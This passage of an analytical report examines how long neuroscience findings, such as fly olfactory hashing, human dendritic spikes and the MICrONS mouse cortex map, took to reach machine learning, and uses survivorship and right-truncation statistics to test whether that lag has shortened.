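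Unlike the ordinary method, the fly's method uses only addition, spreads the input over more cells instead of compressing it, and keeps only the most active cells. Addition takes little computation. In a five-input example from Dasgupta and colleagues, computing three entries of an ordinary code takes 30 operations. The same number of operations is enough for 15 fly cells that each add two inputs.

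They tested both methods on 10,000 items from each of three standard collections: SIFT (image features), GloVe (words) and MNIST (handwritten digits). For each of 1,000 queries, they compared the 200 nearest items according to the codes with the 200 that were really nearest. With four active cells per tag and the same amount of arithmetic for both methods, the fly's method scored 32.4% on SIFT. Picking the four cells at random, which amounts to ordinary hashing, scored 17.7%. A larger network, closer to the fly's proportions, scored 44.8% on MNIST, compared with 16.0% for ordinary hashing. The fly method's advantage was greatest for short codes.

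### An independent test in 2026

The headline figures leave out the extra arithmetic behind the larger network's gain. Senge (2026) points out in *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm* that the network no longer uses the same amount of arithmetic as ordinary hashing. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. The network has ten cells per pixel, and each cell samples a tenth of the pixels, so one tag takes about 784² ≈ 615,000 additions. An ordinary code with four entries takes 2 × 4 × 784 = 6,272 operations, so the network does 98 times as many.

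Senge rebuilt the experiment and found the same pattern, with the fly's method 3.1 times as good on MNIST at four active cells. But when ordinary hashing used as much arithmetic as the fly network, it did better on every dataset. The fly's method is therefore better per active cell but not per operation. That could still be useful on hardware where active units use most of the resources, though Senge did not test this.

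The comparison is closer if ordinary hashing keeps only one bit per entry. On mixtures of odours, with 5% of the cells active, the fly's method scored 0.406. One-bit ordinary hashing scored 0.305 when it used the same amount of arithmetic as the fly's method, and 0.454 when it used the same amount of storage.

This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it does not reproduce the exact 2017 scores, partly because the original paper gives no formula for them. But the objection about arithmetic doesn't depend on those scores, and anyone can check it.

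*Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) revised the earlier finding by reporting that the wiring is not fully random. According to the review *Drosophila olfaction*, signals about food odours meet on the same Kenyon cells more often than chance would predict. When Senge replaced the algorithm's random connections with the measured wiring of four flies, searches were typically 1.6% less accurate than with a shuffled version of the same wiring. So the algorithm works at least as well with the simplified random wiring described in 2013 as with the real circuit. Convolutional networks likewise benefited from using identical filters across the visual field, although the cortex does not use identical filters.

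### How much of the fly hash came from the fly

Locality-sensitive hashing already existed when Dasgupta and his co-authors recognised a version of it in the fly. In a 2017 press release from the Salk Institute, Dasgupta said it had never occurred to him that nature might use similar operations. The overlap is convergence, so only the features that ordinary hashing lacked could transfer from the fly, and some of those had precedents too. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge earlier hashing methods that keep only the largest values, but say they know of none that uses sparse, all-or-nothing connections like the fly's. They cite the 2013 study for this wiring, so it is reasonable to measure the lag from that study.

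The paper also cites work from 2008, 2014 and 2015 for the 5% of cells that stay active, so the lag could be anywhere from two to nine years. Charles Stevens, the neurobiologist who wrote the 2015 paper, was on the team, so again an expert on the biology helped to design the algorithm.

In 2018, a year after the fly hashing paper, Navlakha co-wrote *Improving Similarity Search with High-dimensional Locality-sensitive Hashing*, which extended the method. In *Bio-Inspired Hashing for Unsupervised Similarity Search* (2020), Ryali, Hopfield and colleagues noted that the fly hash can't learn from data because its connections are random. Their version learns its connections, and they report that it beat published results for various hashing methods. This is a better candidate for benchmark success than the 2017 paper, which compared the fly's method with a classical baseline. If the 2020 result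 is counted as the benchmark success, the lag from 2013 is seven years.

Other papers have adapted the idea to new tasks. *Neural Neighborhood Encoding for Classification* (2020) uses fly tags to sort items into categories, and *Approximate Vector Set Search Inspired by Fly Olfactory Neural System* (2024) uses them to search for whole sets of vectors.

Commercial use is harder to trace, and it is unclear whether anyone licensed the method or put it into a working search engine. The Salk Institute's 2018 licensing sheet, *Brain Inspired Algorithms for Improving Similarity Search*, mentions a patent application and claims that the method cuts computation by a factor of four to five. Senge's count suggests that any saving depends heavily on the size of the network.

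### Why one ordinary unit cannot compute exclusive-or

The second case concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon et al., 3 January 2020) reported a new kind of electrical spike in the dendrites of human cortical neurons, studied in tissue outside the body. The spike was largest when the input just reached the threshold, and stronger input made it smaller.

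This is interesting because a single standard artificial unit can't compute exclusive-or, the rule "one or the other, but not both". Such a unit, with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above 0. To compute exclusive-or, it must not fire when both inputs are off, so b can't be above 0. It must fire when either input is on alone, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be above 0, and so must their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must be above 0 as well, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, which breaks the rule.

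A response that rises and then falls avoids it, because two inputs together can push the sum past the peak. Gidon et al. used a computer model of the cell to show that the dendrite could compute exclusive-or in this way. According to the review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, the cell body in the model fires whenever at least one input is present, so the popular claim that one human neuron computes exclusive-or is slightly imprecise.

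The idea also predates 2020. *XOR at a Single Vertex* (2010) cites a 1993 paper on the exclusive-or function of a single branched neuron. A lag measured from that paper would be 27 years.

### From the dendrite to an activation function

An activation function turns a unit's weighted sum into its output. A common one, ReLU, outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In March 2020, less than three months after the dendrite paper, a preprint proposed a replacement based on the new recordings. Georgescu, Ionescu and colleagues (2020), in *Non-linear Neurons with Human-like Apical Dendrite Activations*, defined the apical dendrite activation (ADA) as

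ADA(x) = max(0, x) · e^(−αx + c)

where α sets the width of the peak and c its height. To show that one unit is enough for exclusive-or, they set both weights to 5, b to −4, and α and c to 1:

| Inputs | Weighted sum | Output | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| One on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both on | 6 | 0.04 | 0 |

They then swapped ADA for ReLU in larger networks. These results appear to come from a 2021 revision of the preprint:

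| Task | ReLU | ADA |
|---|---|---|
| Telling Romanian from Moldavian news articles | 92.79% | 93.68% |
| Identifying types of clothing (VGG-9 network) | 93.39% | 93.84% |
| Recognising emotion in a voice | 62.28% | 64.53% |
| Predicting gender from a photograph | 88.56% | 88.49% |
| Estimating age from a photograph (average error) | 6.39 years | 5.91 years |

Most of these gains are small but statistically significant. ADA lengthened training by 15 to 20%. A more elaborate unit, which adds a ReLU branch to an ADA branch, scored 91.65% on gender, against 88.50% for a unit with two ReLU branches. The ADA-ReLU unit has twice as many weights as a standard unit and took 60 to 100% longer to train.

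The gains probably don't come from the ability to compute exclusive-or. Georgescu and colleagues point out that two existing activation functions, the bell-shaped RBF and Swish, can also do it in a single unit, yet both usually did worse than ReLU in these tests. Swish scored 16.66% on the voice task, no better than guessing among six emotions. The learning rate and similar settings had been tuned for ReLU, so this failure may be due more to the settings than to Swish itself. ADA was tested with the same settings, but its own two parameters were tuned for each task.

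Part of the biological argument also looks decorative. Besides citing the dendrite recordings, the paper justifies the falling curve by comparing it to the way people tire of a favourite dish.

### What has happened to the dendrite finding since

Georgescu and colleagues released a final version in 2023 with more tests on ImageNet. ADA has not become a commonly used activation function, and there is no evidence that any widely used AI system depends on it.

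Neuroscientists are still working out what these dendrites do. In a news item reposted by ECN Berlin, Matthew Larkum, one of the researchers behind the recordings, said that almost nothing was known about such dendrites in other species, and that information was also missing on how they work when the whole brain is active. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, simulated human neurons of three shapes and found that exclusive-or depended on when signals arrived. If the signals were spread out in time, strong combined input held the dendrite at a high voltage and stopped it from spiking, as exclusive-or requires. This effect broke down when all the signals arrived at once.

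An ADA unit copies the shape of the response but leaves out timing, which the response depends on, at least in these simulations. This doesn't necessarily make ADA a worse activation function, but it shows how little of the biology engineers had to understand before they could use it.

### From first use to standard use

| | Fly hash | ADA |
|---|---|---|
| Finding published | April 2013 | January 2020 |
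| First use | November 2017 | March 2020 |
| Benchmark success | 2020, for a version that learns | Doubtful |
| Standard use | No sign of it | No sign of it |

A preprint that cites a discovery within three months shows that somebody read about the discovery quickly and was able to build on it, but not that other engineers adopted the result. ADA was also unusually easy to produce. Gidon et al. had already explained what their recordings meant for computation, and an activation function is a single formula that researchers can try in existing networks on existing data, whereas Fukushima had to design a whole architecture.

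The two lags are also measured differently, ADA's to a preprint and the fly hash's to a journal article that Dasgupta and colleagues had submitted nine months earlier. Measured to the final 2023 version, ADA's lag would be three years, close to the fly hash's four.

It is too early to call either method a failure. The neocognitron took 32 years to go from first use to the start of standard use. Nine years after that first use, which is the fly hash's age now, its descendants had only just begun to read zip codes well. But a shortage of data and computing power held those networks back. Engineers have been able to test ADA in large networks since it appeared, so six years without wide adoption are stronger evidence against it than they would have been against the neocognitron.

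## Programmes funded to carry brain findings into AI

Funded programmes largely avoid the survivorship bias that affects most of the cases so far, because the funder announces the goals before anyone knows whether the work will succeed. Two American programmes set out to turn brain research into better machine learning. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began one in 2016 to map a piece of mouse brain. DARPA, the defence department's research agency, announced the other in 2017, on machines that keep learning. Both attracted attention at launch for their ambition, so this report would probably have included them even if they had produced nothing.

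### What MICrONS set out to do

IARPA called for proposals for its Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) programme in January 2015, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Artificial intelligence and new levels of machine learning* (2015). Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* reported that IARPA committed $100 million and recruited three teams to study how one cubic millimetre of brain computes and use the findings to improve algorithms. Carnegie Mellon University's share was $12 million over five years (Spice, 2016). The Allen Institute received an $18.7 million contract for its part of a joint project with Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton University.

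IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* lists fairly specific goals for machine learning, including one-shot learning (recognising something from a single example) and unsupervised clustering (sorting items that nobody has labelled). IARPA expected the teams to build "ever more capable" algorithms during the programme as they learned more about the brain, so it is fair to ask what they had built by its end.

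### The map of a cubic millimetre

The map combines the activity of cells with the wiring between them. The Allen Institute's *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain* describes how three groups divided the work. One group recorded the activity of cells in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched films. Allen Institute researchers then cut the same tissue into more than 25,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. Finally, a Princeton team used machine learning to trace the cells and their connections from slice to slice.

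*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) reported recordings from about 75,000 neurons in a volume containing more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. It was one of ten papers that the consortium published in April 2025. Engineers could explore the data before then, through a public website the consortium opened in 2021.

Machine learning clearly helped neuroscience here, since tracing half a billion synapses by hand would be hopeless. The programme was also meant to use neuroscience to improve machine learning, but there is much less evidence that it did.

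### Training a network to see more like a mouse

IARPA's *MICrONS* (2022), a two-page summary of the finished programme, claims that in mid-2019 an algorithm informed by neuroscience outperformed the state of the art for the first time. It does not name the algorithm, the task or the rival methods. It also reports that the final algorithms handled noise better when analysing difficult visual scenes. It lists one-shot learning as a keyword but gives no result for it.

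A paper from a Baylor-led group fits this description, though IARPA's summary does not mention it. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used recordings from mice to make a convolutional network less sensitive to noise. Their method has three steps:

1. Show mice thousands of photographs and record from the visual cortex, up to about 8,000 cells at a time.
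2. For each pair of photographs, calculate how similar the two patterns of brain activity are, on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. Train a network to classify other photographs, with a penalty whenever it represents a pair from step 2 as more or less similar than the mouse brain does.

The network minimises

L = L_task + α[artanh(S_network) − artanh(S_mouse)]²

where L_task is the ordinary classification error, the two S terms are the similarities, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The function artanh stretches the scale near its ends, so that the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 counts for more than the difference between 0.10 and 0.15. Suppose the mouse brain gives two photographs a similarity of 0.8 and the network gives them 0.2. The squared term is then (1.10 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.80. If training raises the network's similarity to 0.6, the term falls to about 0.16.

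The network trained this way correctly classified about 50% of small greyscale photographs with the heaviest random noise, compared with about 20% for the same network trained normally. It also better resisted adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a network. However, it was slightly less accurate on clean images and took about twice as long to train.

Li and colleagues checked whether the mouse data mattered by repeating the training with shuffled similarities and with similarities taken from another artificial network. Both helped somewhat, but less than the real similarities from the mouse data. The raw recordings did not give the same benefit, because brain cells respond differently each time the mouse sees the same image. The researchers had to train a model to predict the cells' responses and use its cleaner predictions instead.

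These controls make it likely that something specific to the mouse brain improved the network. But nobody had to understand what that was, whereas IARPA wanted the teams to discover the brain's algorithms and reuse them. The transfer lag is also zero by construction, since the same paper presents the recordings and their use in machine learning. Comparing it with the neocognitron's 18-year lag would be misleading, because that lag began with a published finding that an engineer elsewhere later picked up.

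Some other research has used this approach. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) also reports greater robustness, this time with monkey data. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) trained networks with another laboratory's published recordings from three anaesthetised monkeys. There is no sign that training on brain recordings has become a default for image recognition.

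### Wiring a network like mouse cortex

Li and colleagues used the brain-cell activity in MICrONS, but not the wiring. *BioNIC*, a January 2026 preprint by Prasanth and Tivnan, uses the wiring. They arranged the 1,183 excitatory neurons from one column of the map into four layers of a network. They then multiplied each weight between two neurons by 1 if the map showed a connection and by 0 if it didn't, so that only connections found in the mouse could carry a signal.

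The network sorted small photographs of faces into seven emotions with 59.8% accuracy. This is lower than two results Prasanth and Tivnan cite, 73.3% for a conventional network and 71.2% for the winner of a 2013 contest on the same collection, although they describe their result as comparable to conventional models.

It is also unclear from the score whether the mouse wiring helped. The network has ordinary convolutional layers, an attention mechanism borrowed from earlier engineering work, and several other features, any of which could account for much of its accuracy. Senge's test of the fly hash, in which real wiring did slightly worse than shuffled wiring, gives some reason to doubt that the mouse wiring helped.

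BioNIC qualifies as a documented transfer because it cites the map, and the map determines which connections the network has. If it was the first network to use this map, the lag to first use was nine months counting from the April 2025 papers, or about five years counting from the 2021 release. The longer figure is more informative because the data were usable from 2021.

### Lifelong Learning Machines

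DARPA's programme addressed catastrophic forgetting, the problem that elastic weight consolidation (EWC) was designed to reduce. The four-year plan had two lines of work (DARPA, 2017). The first would build systems that apply past experience to new situations, along with ways to monitor these systems and limit how far they could adapt. The second would study how living things learn, to identify biological mechanisms that engineers could turn into computations (DARPA, 2019).

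One mechanism the researchers used was replay. In 2020 Gido van de Ven, Hava Siegelmann and Andreas Tolias, with support from both DARPA's programme and MICrONS, published a method in which a network generates approximate versions of its own earlier internal activity and trains on them alongside new examples. The network therefore doesn't need a growing store of old examples, the requirement that had discouraged the EWC team from using replay. Among methods that kept no old examples, theirs performed best on a difficult test with 100 categories of photographs, though that test mainly matters to specialists in continual learning.

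This method's lag is hard to determine. Counting from Wilson and McNaughton's recordings gives 26 years, but the 2020 paper modified engineers' existing replay method to make it more like the brain.

Siegelmann, who managed the programme in its early years, said in 2019 that it was making "significant progress", without giving measurements. By October 2021 the programme had a new manager and was in its second phase, which concentrated on practical systems. DARPA's *Lifelong Learning Machines Workshop* (2021) was partly about moving the results into systems in use. No widely used AI system is known to depend on a method from the programme. EWC came out about three months before DARPA announced its plans for the programme.

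### Is ten years too short?

Supporters of MICrONS can reasonably reply that basic science needs longer. John Ngai directs the BRAIN Initiative, the US National Institutes of Health neuroscience programme that helped to fund the map. In the initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, he considers whether learning how the brain learns can improve AI, and judges the answer now "closer to 'yes'". But the discoveries he lists are about the brain, such as wiring patterns specific to certain cell types, and he expects them to inform AI later.

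The programme also aimed to produce better models of the brain. In Neuroscience News' *World's Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*, David Markowitz, a former manager of MICrONS, calls the map the first platform for studying how the brain's structure relates to its function at the scale needed to understand intelligence. By that standard the programme succeeded. However, MICrONS Explorer's *A virtual observatory of the cortex* presents insight into the cortex as a means to better machine learning, so success in neuroscience doesn't fully answer whether the programme improved algorithms.

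The argument for allowing more time is strongest for the wiring map, which has been public for only five years. Five years after Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper, Fukushima had not yet published even his first network with hand-set connections, and the perceptron came nine years after Hebb's proposal. The map has not yet changed machine learning, but it is not behind the pace of those early successes. The argument is weaker for the algorithms that IARPA expected during the programme, because IARPA set that deadline itself.

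Two programmes are also too few to estimate the chance of success well. If each independently had a 50% chance of producing a method in standard use by now, both would fail 25% of the time, so the record is quite compatible with even odds. If each had an 80% chance, both would fail only 4% of the time. The programmes are therefore decent evidence against the view that money and a deadline make a transfer nearly certain within a decade, but weak evidence about whether the lag has changed, particularly since they have not been compared with a similar programme from before 2000.

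### The case for investing in NeuroAI

In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), a group of 27 researchers, call for a much larger effort to carry brain findings into AI. They argue that AI is weakest at what animals do easily, such as handling objects and coping with unfamiliar surroundings. They think human intelligence is built on these abilities, and that engineers could reproduce them sooner by studying how animals' brains produce them. The group includes Clopath, who worked on EWC, as well as LeCun and Tolias.

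"Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI" proposes a goal called the embodied Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge holds written conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The embodied version compares an artificial animal's behaviour with a real animal's. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, or an artificial squirrel jump between trees. Researchers would start with simple animals such as worms and work up through flies, fish and rodents to primates. They would work mostly in simulation before trying robots.

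Zador and colleagues ask for researchers to be trained in both neuroscience and AI, a shared computing platform for developing and testing virtual animals, and more basic research on how brains compute. They want government funding, ideally with support from industry, but do not name a sum. Their embodied Turing test is still a proposal for a family of benchmarks, without the fixed tasks and agreed scores that made ImageNet useful.

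They cite the 1997 dopamine paper among the findings that directly inspired reinforcement learning, but Sutton had published the relevant algorithm nine years earlier. They are more convincing when they answer the common objection that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. Aviation pioneers did study birds, they point out, and an engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would still do well to study them. This is a good argument for using neuroscience to build robots that must move like animals, but a weaker one for using it on tasks that a machine can do well in some quite different way.

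Zador and colleagues say that much of machine learning still builds on methods inspired by decades-old neuroscience, and that only a minority of researchers bring in newer findings. If so, the short recent lags may describe a small group of people who work in both fields and reveal little about how quickly most engineers use new neuroscience.

### Where the money is

In 2021 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, pledged $500 million over 15 years for Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence together. The pledge averages about $33 million a year, and the total is five times the budget announced for MICrONS.

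Public funding for the underlying neuroscience has been less steady. Congress has funded the BRAIN Initiative through both NIH's regular budget and the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set varying annual amounts in advance. The table's figures come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* through 2025 and from The Transmitter for 2026. US fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year.

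| Fiscal year | Regular budget ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The BRAIN Initiative's budget fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025. The partial recovery in 2026 came almost entirely from the Cures Act, whose funding ends that year. If the regular budget stays at $234 million, the total for 2027 will be about two-thirds below the 2023 peak. In the spring of 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million to prevent this drop, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. A House committee's bill from June would raise NIH's overall budget by 0.2%, to $47.3 billion, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill*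 (2026). That leaves little room for the increase the organisations requested unless other research loses money.

Private investment in American AI was about $109 billion in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, roughly 270 times the BRAIN Initiative's budget for that year. This ratio understates the gap between mainstream AI and NeuroAI funding, because the BRAIN Initiative's priorities are research tools, maps of the brain's cells and knowledge that could lead to treatments. Improving AI is at most a side benefit of most of that work.

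## Why recent lags look short: the cases compared

The average lag to first use falls from 14 years in the early cases to about 6 in the recent ones. But any list of successful transfers can include a recent finding only if it has already been used, which excludes long lags, and this effect alone could produce a fall of about that size.

### The cases side by side

Figures in brackets are lags in years from the publication of the finding.

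| Finding | Published | First use | Benchmark success | Standard use | Documented link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron as a switch | 1943 | 1958 (15) | No clear date | About 2012 (69) | Good, but starts from a theory |
| Hebb's proposal | 1949 | 1958 (9) | No clear date | About 2012 (63) | Good, but starts from a theory |
| Simple and complex cells | 1962 | 1980 (18) | 1989 (27) | 2012 (50) | Strong for the alternating layers |
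| Dopamine and reward | 1990–1993 | None | None | None | None: the algorithm dates from 1988 |
| Hippocampal replay | 1994 | None: the method dates from 1991 | 2013, on Atari games | About 2015, in one branch | Weak: mostly convergence |
| Grid cells | 2005 | 2018 (13) | Only in the researchers' own mazes | No | Moderate |
| Theory behind episodic control | 2007 | 2016 (9) | Partial | No | Good, but starts from a theory |
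| Stable dendritic spines | 2009 | 2016 (7) | 2016 (7), on scrambled digits | No | Good for the general idea |
| Fly smell wiring | 2013 | 2017 (4) | 2020 (7), for a version that learns | No | Strong for the sparse connections |
| Spikes in human dendrites | 2020 | 2020 (0) | 2021 (1), if one claim holds | No | Strong |
| Wiring map of mouse cortex | 2021 | 2026 (5) | No | No | Strong |

The table leaves out the network trained on mouse recordings, because a single paper presented both the recordings and their use.

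Histories of the field broadly agree on the dates for the convolutional network. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) gives 1980, 1989 and 2012. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) dates the neocognitron to 1979 rather than 1980, which would shorten its lag by a year.

The benchmark date for human dendrites is much less secure. *Biologically Inspired Oscillating Activation Functions Can Bridge the Performance Gap* (2021) cites the same dendrite recordings as ADA and proposes four more activation functions. It claims that they beat all known activation functions on three image benchmarks, but the evidence comes from the paper's own tests. It is better to count findings than papers, because counting this paper as a separate case would add another very short lag to the recent group without any new discovery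 about the brain.

### The trend at each end point

The early lags to first use are 9, 15 and 18 years, and the recent ones are 0, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 13. The two groups overlap, since grid cells were first used in a learning agent 13 years after their discovery, while the perceptron came 9 years after Hebb's proposal.

There are too few reliable figures for the lag to benchmark success to establish a trend. The only early figure is the convolutional network's 27 years. The three recent figures, of 1, 7 and 7 years, all depend on a generous definition of benchmark success. Scrambled digits, for example, are a test used mainly by researchers who study forgetting in neural networks, while the 1989 convolutional network read real zip codes.

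In the early cases, ideas from neuroscience took 50 to 69 years to become standard in machine learning. No recent documented transfer has become standard. Experience replay is standard, but it isn't clear that it drew on neuroscience, so there is no recent lag to compare with the early ones.

The lag therefore visibly falls only when it is measured to first use. Among the recent findings, that lag also falls, from 13 years for the 2005 finding to 0 for the 2020 one. But apart from the mouse wiring map, these findings were all first used between 2016 and 2020, even though they were published over a span of 15 years. If engineers take up old and new findings at about the same time, the newer ones will have shorter lags. A burst of interest in the brain would explain this pattern just as well as a real fall in the lag.

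### Findings that nobody used

The usual histories trace a successful method back to its origins, so they can lead only to findings that somebody used. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) calls convolutional networks the most widely used biologically inspired technique and traces them to Hubel and Wiesel. *Deep Neural Networks* (2017) credits the same neuroscientists with the key ideas behind deep networks.

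Suppose engineers use 30 of every 100 neuroscience findings from the 1960s and 3 of every 100 from the 1990s, after an average of ten years in both cases. A list of successes would show the same lag for both decades, even though engineers used ten times as large a share of the findings from the 1960s.

Survivorship bias can also create a false trend if it affects old and new cases differently. People remember the early transfers because they led to methods that now dominate machine learning, whereas the recent cases in the table include ADA, which few engineers use. If an engineer in 1965 had turned a new finding into a program within months and it had led to nothing, probably nobody would list it today. Fukushima's 1969 network came only seven years after Hubel and Wiesel's paper, but it might be forgotten too if he had not gone on to build the neocognitron. The early record may therefore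 be missing an unknown number of quick failures of the kind that the recent record includes.

The unused findings were also not necessarily useless. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments that researchers had tried in animals. The treatments that went on to human trials had limited brain damage in animals about as well as those that did not. Engineers may be no more systematic in choosing among findings about the brain.

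### How an unchanging lag can seem to shrink

Right truncation is easiest to see in an epidemic. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, consider a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March can be in the sample only if they died within 16 days. For someone whose symptoms began on 31 March, the limit is 5 days. People who fell ill later will therefore seem to have died faster, even if the disease has not changed.

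The same thing happens with findings. Suppose every lag comes from one exponential distribution with mean μ, whatever the year of publication. In such a distribution, an unused finding has the same chance of being taken up next year however old it is. After w years, only findings with lags of at most w can be on the list of successes, and their average lag is

μ − w/(e^(w/μ) − 1)

The term subtracted from μ is the effect of the missing long lags. It is close to zero when w is many times μ. When w is small, the average is slightly less than half of w, almost regardless of μ, so the lags of very recent findings mostly reflect how recent the findings are.

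The table gives the results for 2026. The last column repeats the calculation with a mean of 14 years, the average of the three early lags to first use.

| Year of finding | Years elapsed | Share used by 2026 (μ = 25) | Average observed lag (μ = 25) | Average observed lag (μ = 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66 | 93% | 20 | 13 |
| 1980 | 46 | 84% | 16 | 12 |
| 2000 | 26 | 65% | 11 | 9 |
| 2015 | 11 | 36% | 5 | 5 |

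When the mean lag is 25 years, it seems to fall by three quarters between findings from 1960 and findings from 2015, even though the actual lag has not changed.

The model also fits the real cases well. The four recent transfers that started from experiments are grid cells, dendritic spines, fly wiring and human dendrites. If the mean lag had stayed at 14 years, findings of those ages that were in use by 2026 should have an average lag of 5.8 years. The actual average is 6. Adding episodic control and the wiring map changes the prediction to 5.5 years and the actual average to 6.3.

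The short recent lags are about what one would expect without any acceleration. This does not prove that the lag has stayed the same, because the exponential distribution is a convenient assumption and an average of three early lags is a poor estimate.

### Grouping the cases by year of use

Grouping transfers by the year engineers made them avoids right truncation. Every transfer made in 1980 is already complete, whatever its lag. But this grouping usually makes recent lags look too long, because later engineers have older findings to draw on.

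Suppose neuroscientists started to produce useful findings in 1940, at a steady rate, and the lags again have a mean of 25 years. An engineer in 1960 could not have used a finding more than 20 years old. The earlier formula for the average lag still applies, but w now counts the years from 1940 to the year of use. It gives 9 years for transfers made in 1960, 15 for 1980 and 22 for 2020, so the lag seems to more than double even though it has not changed.

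But neuroscience has not grown at a steady rate. If the number of findings rises by 4% a year, recent ones make up a larger share of the total, and the three averages become 7, 11 and 12 years. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) calls the equivalent problem in epidemiology dynamical bias. People infected recently are overrepresented while an epidemic grows and underrepresented while it shrinks, so delays grouped by when they end can come out too short or too long. A surge in neuroscience publications could likewise make the lag seem to fall.

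When grouped by year of use, the real lags fall from 9–18 years before 2000 to 0–13 years since 2016. Because this grouping would normally make lags seem to grow, the fall is the best evidence in the table for a real acceleration, but it is not strong. With 4% growth and an unchanged mean lag of 14 years, the model predicts an average lag of about 9 years for transfers made in 2020, not far above the 6 or 7 in the record. Survivorship bias could account for some of the remaining difference.

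### How little seven lags can prove

A permutation test measures how easily chance could produce a difference between two groups. With three early lags and four recent ones, there are 35 ways to label three of the seven "early" and the rest "recent". The one-sided p-value is the share of these labelings in which the average early lag exceeds the average recent lag by at least as much as it does in the actual data.

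Only one of the 35 piles contains the three longest lags, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. To reach it, every recent lag would have to be shorter than every early one. The four experimental cases miss this because of grid cells, and their p-value is 2/35. Other defensible choices change the result a great deal:

| Choice of cases and dates | Early lags | Recent lags | p-value |
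|---|---|---|---|
| Four experimental cases | 9, 15, 18 | 0, 4, 7, 13 | 2/35 ≈ 0.06 |
| With episodic control and the wiring map | 9, 15, 18 | 0, 4, 5, 7, 9, 13 | 3/84 ≈ 0.04 |
| Four cases, with Fukushima's 1969 network as first use | 7, 9, 15 | 0, 4, 7, 13 | 6/35 ≈ 0.17 |
| Four cases, with the dendrite finding dated to 1993 | 9, 15, 18 | 4, 7, 13, 27 | 15/35 ≈ 0.43 |

The last row counts the lag from the 1993 paper on exclusive-or in a branched neuron, which *XOR at a Single Vertex* cites. With this earlier starting date, the shortest lag in the table becomes the longest.

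Even these p-values make the evidence seem stronger than it is, because two of the early lags end with the same paper by Rosenblatt. If the perceptron counts only once, leaving two early lags and four recent ones, they can be arranged in just 15 ways. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/15, or about 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Shuffling also assumes that, without a real change, any of the lags could equally have occurred in either period. Right truncation makes this false, because a finding from 2020 cannot have had a lag of 18 years by 2026. If all seven lags came from an unchanging exponential distribution with a mean of 25 years, and engineers had used all seven findings by 2026, every recent lag would be shorter than every early one about 24% of the time, or about 13% of the time with a mean of 14 years. The permutation test gives a chance of 3%. So even a perfect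 separation between the two groups would be only modest evidence that the lag had fallen.

### Correcting for the missing long lags

Statisticians developed much of the theory for such data during the AIDS epidemic. *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* describes the problem in people infected by blood transfusions. Researchers could identify only those who had developed AIDS by the end of the study, so the data overrepresented short incubation periods.

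One correction compares each lag only with the lags that could have been observed for that finding. For an exponential distribution, a finding with lag t and w years elapsed contributes

(1/μ)e^(−t/μ) / (1 − e^(−w/μ))

The denominator is the probability that the lag is at most w. Multiplying these terms across the cases gives the likelihood, and the best estimate of μ is the value that makes the likelihood largest. For the four recent experimental cases, that value is about 17 years, which is nearly three times their uncorrected average and longer than the early average of 14 years.

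However, the 95% confidence range runs from about 3 years to infinity. The four lags are consistent with a huge acceleration, no change or a slowdown.

Seaman and colleagues also describe a method that does not assume a particular distribution. It starts with the longest lag and works down. At each lag, it counts only findings that are old enough to have shown a lag of that length and whose own lag is no longer than that. Here it is for the same four cases:

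| Lag in years | Findings counted | Share with exactly this lag | Estimated share with this lag or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

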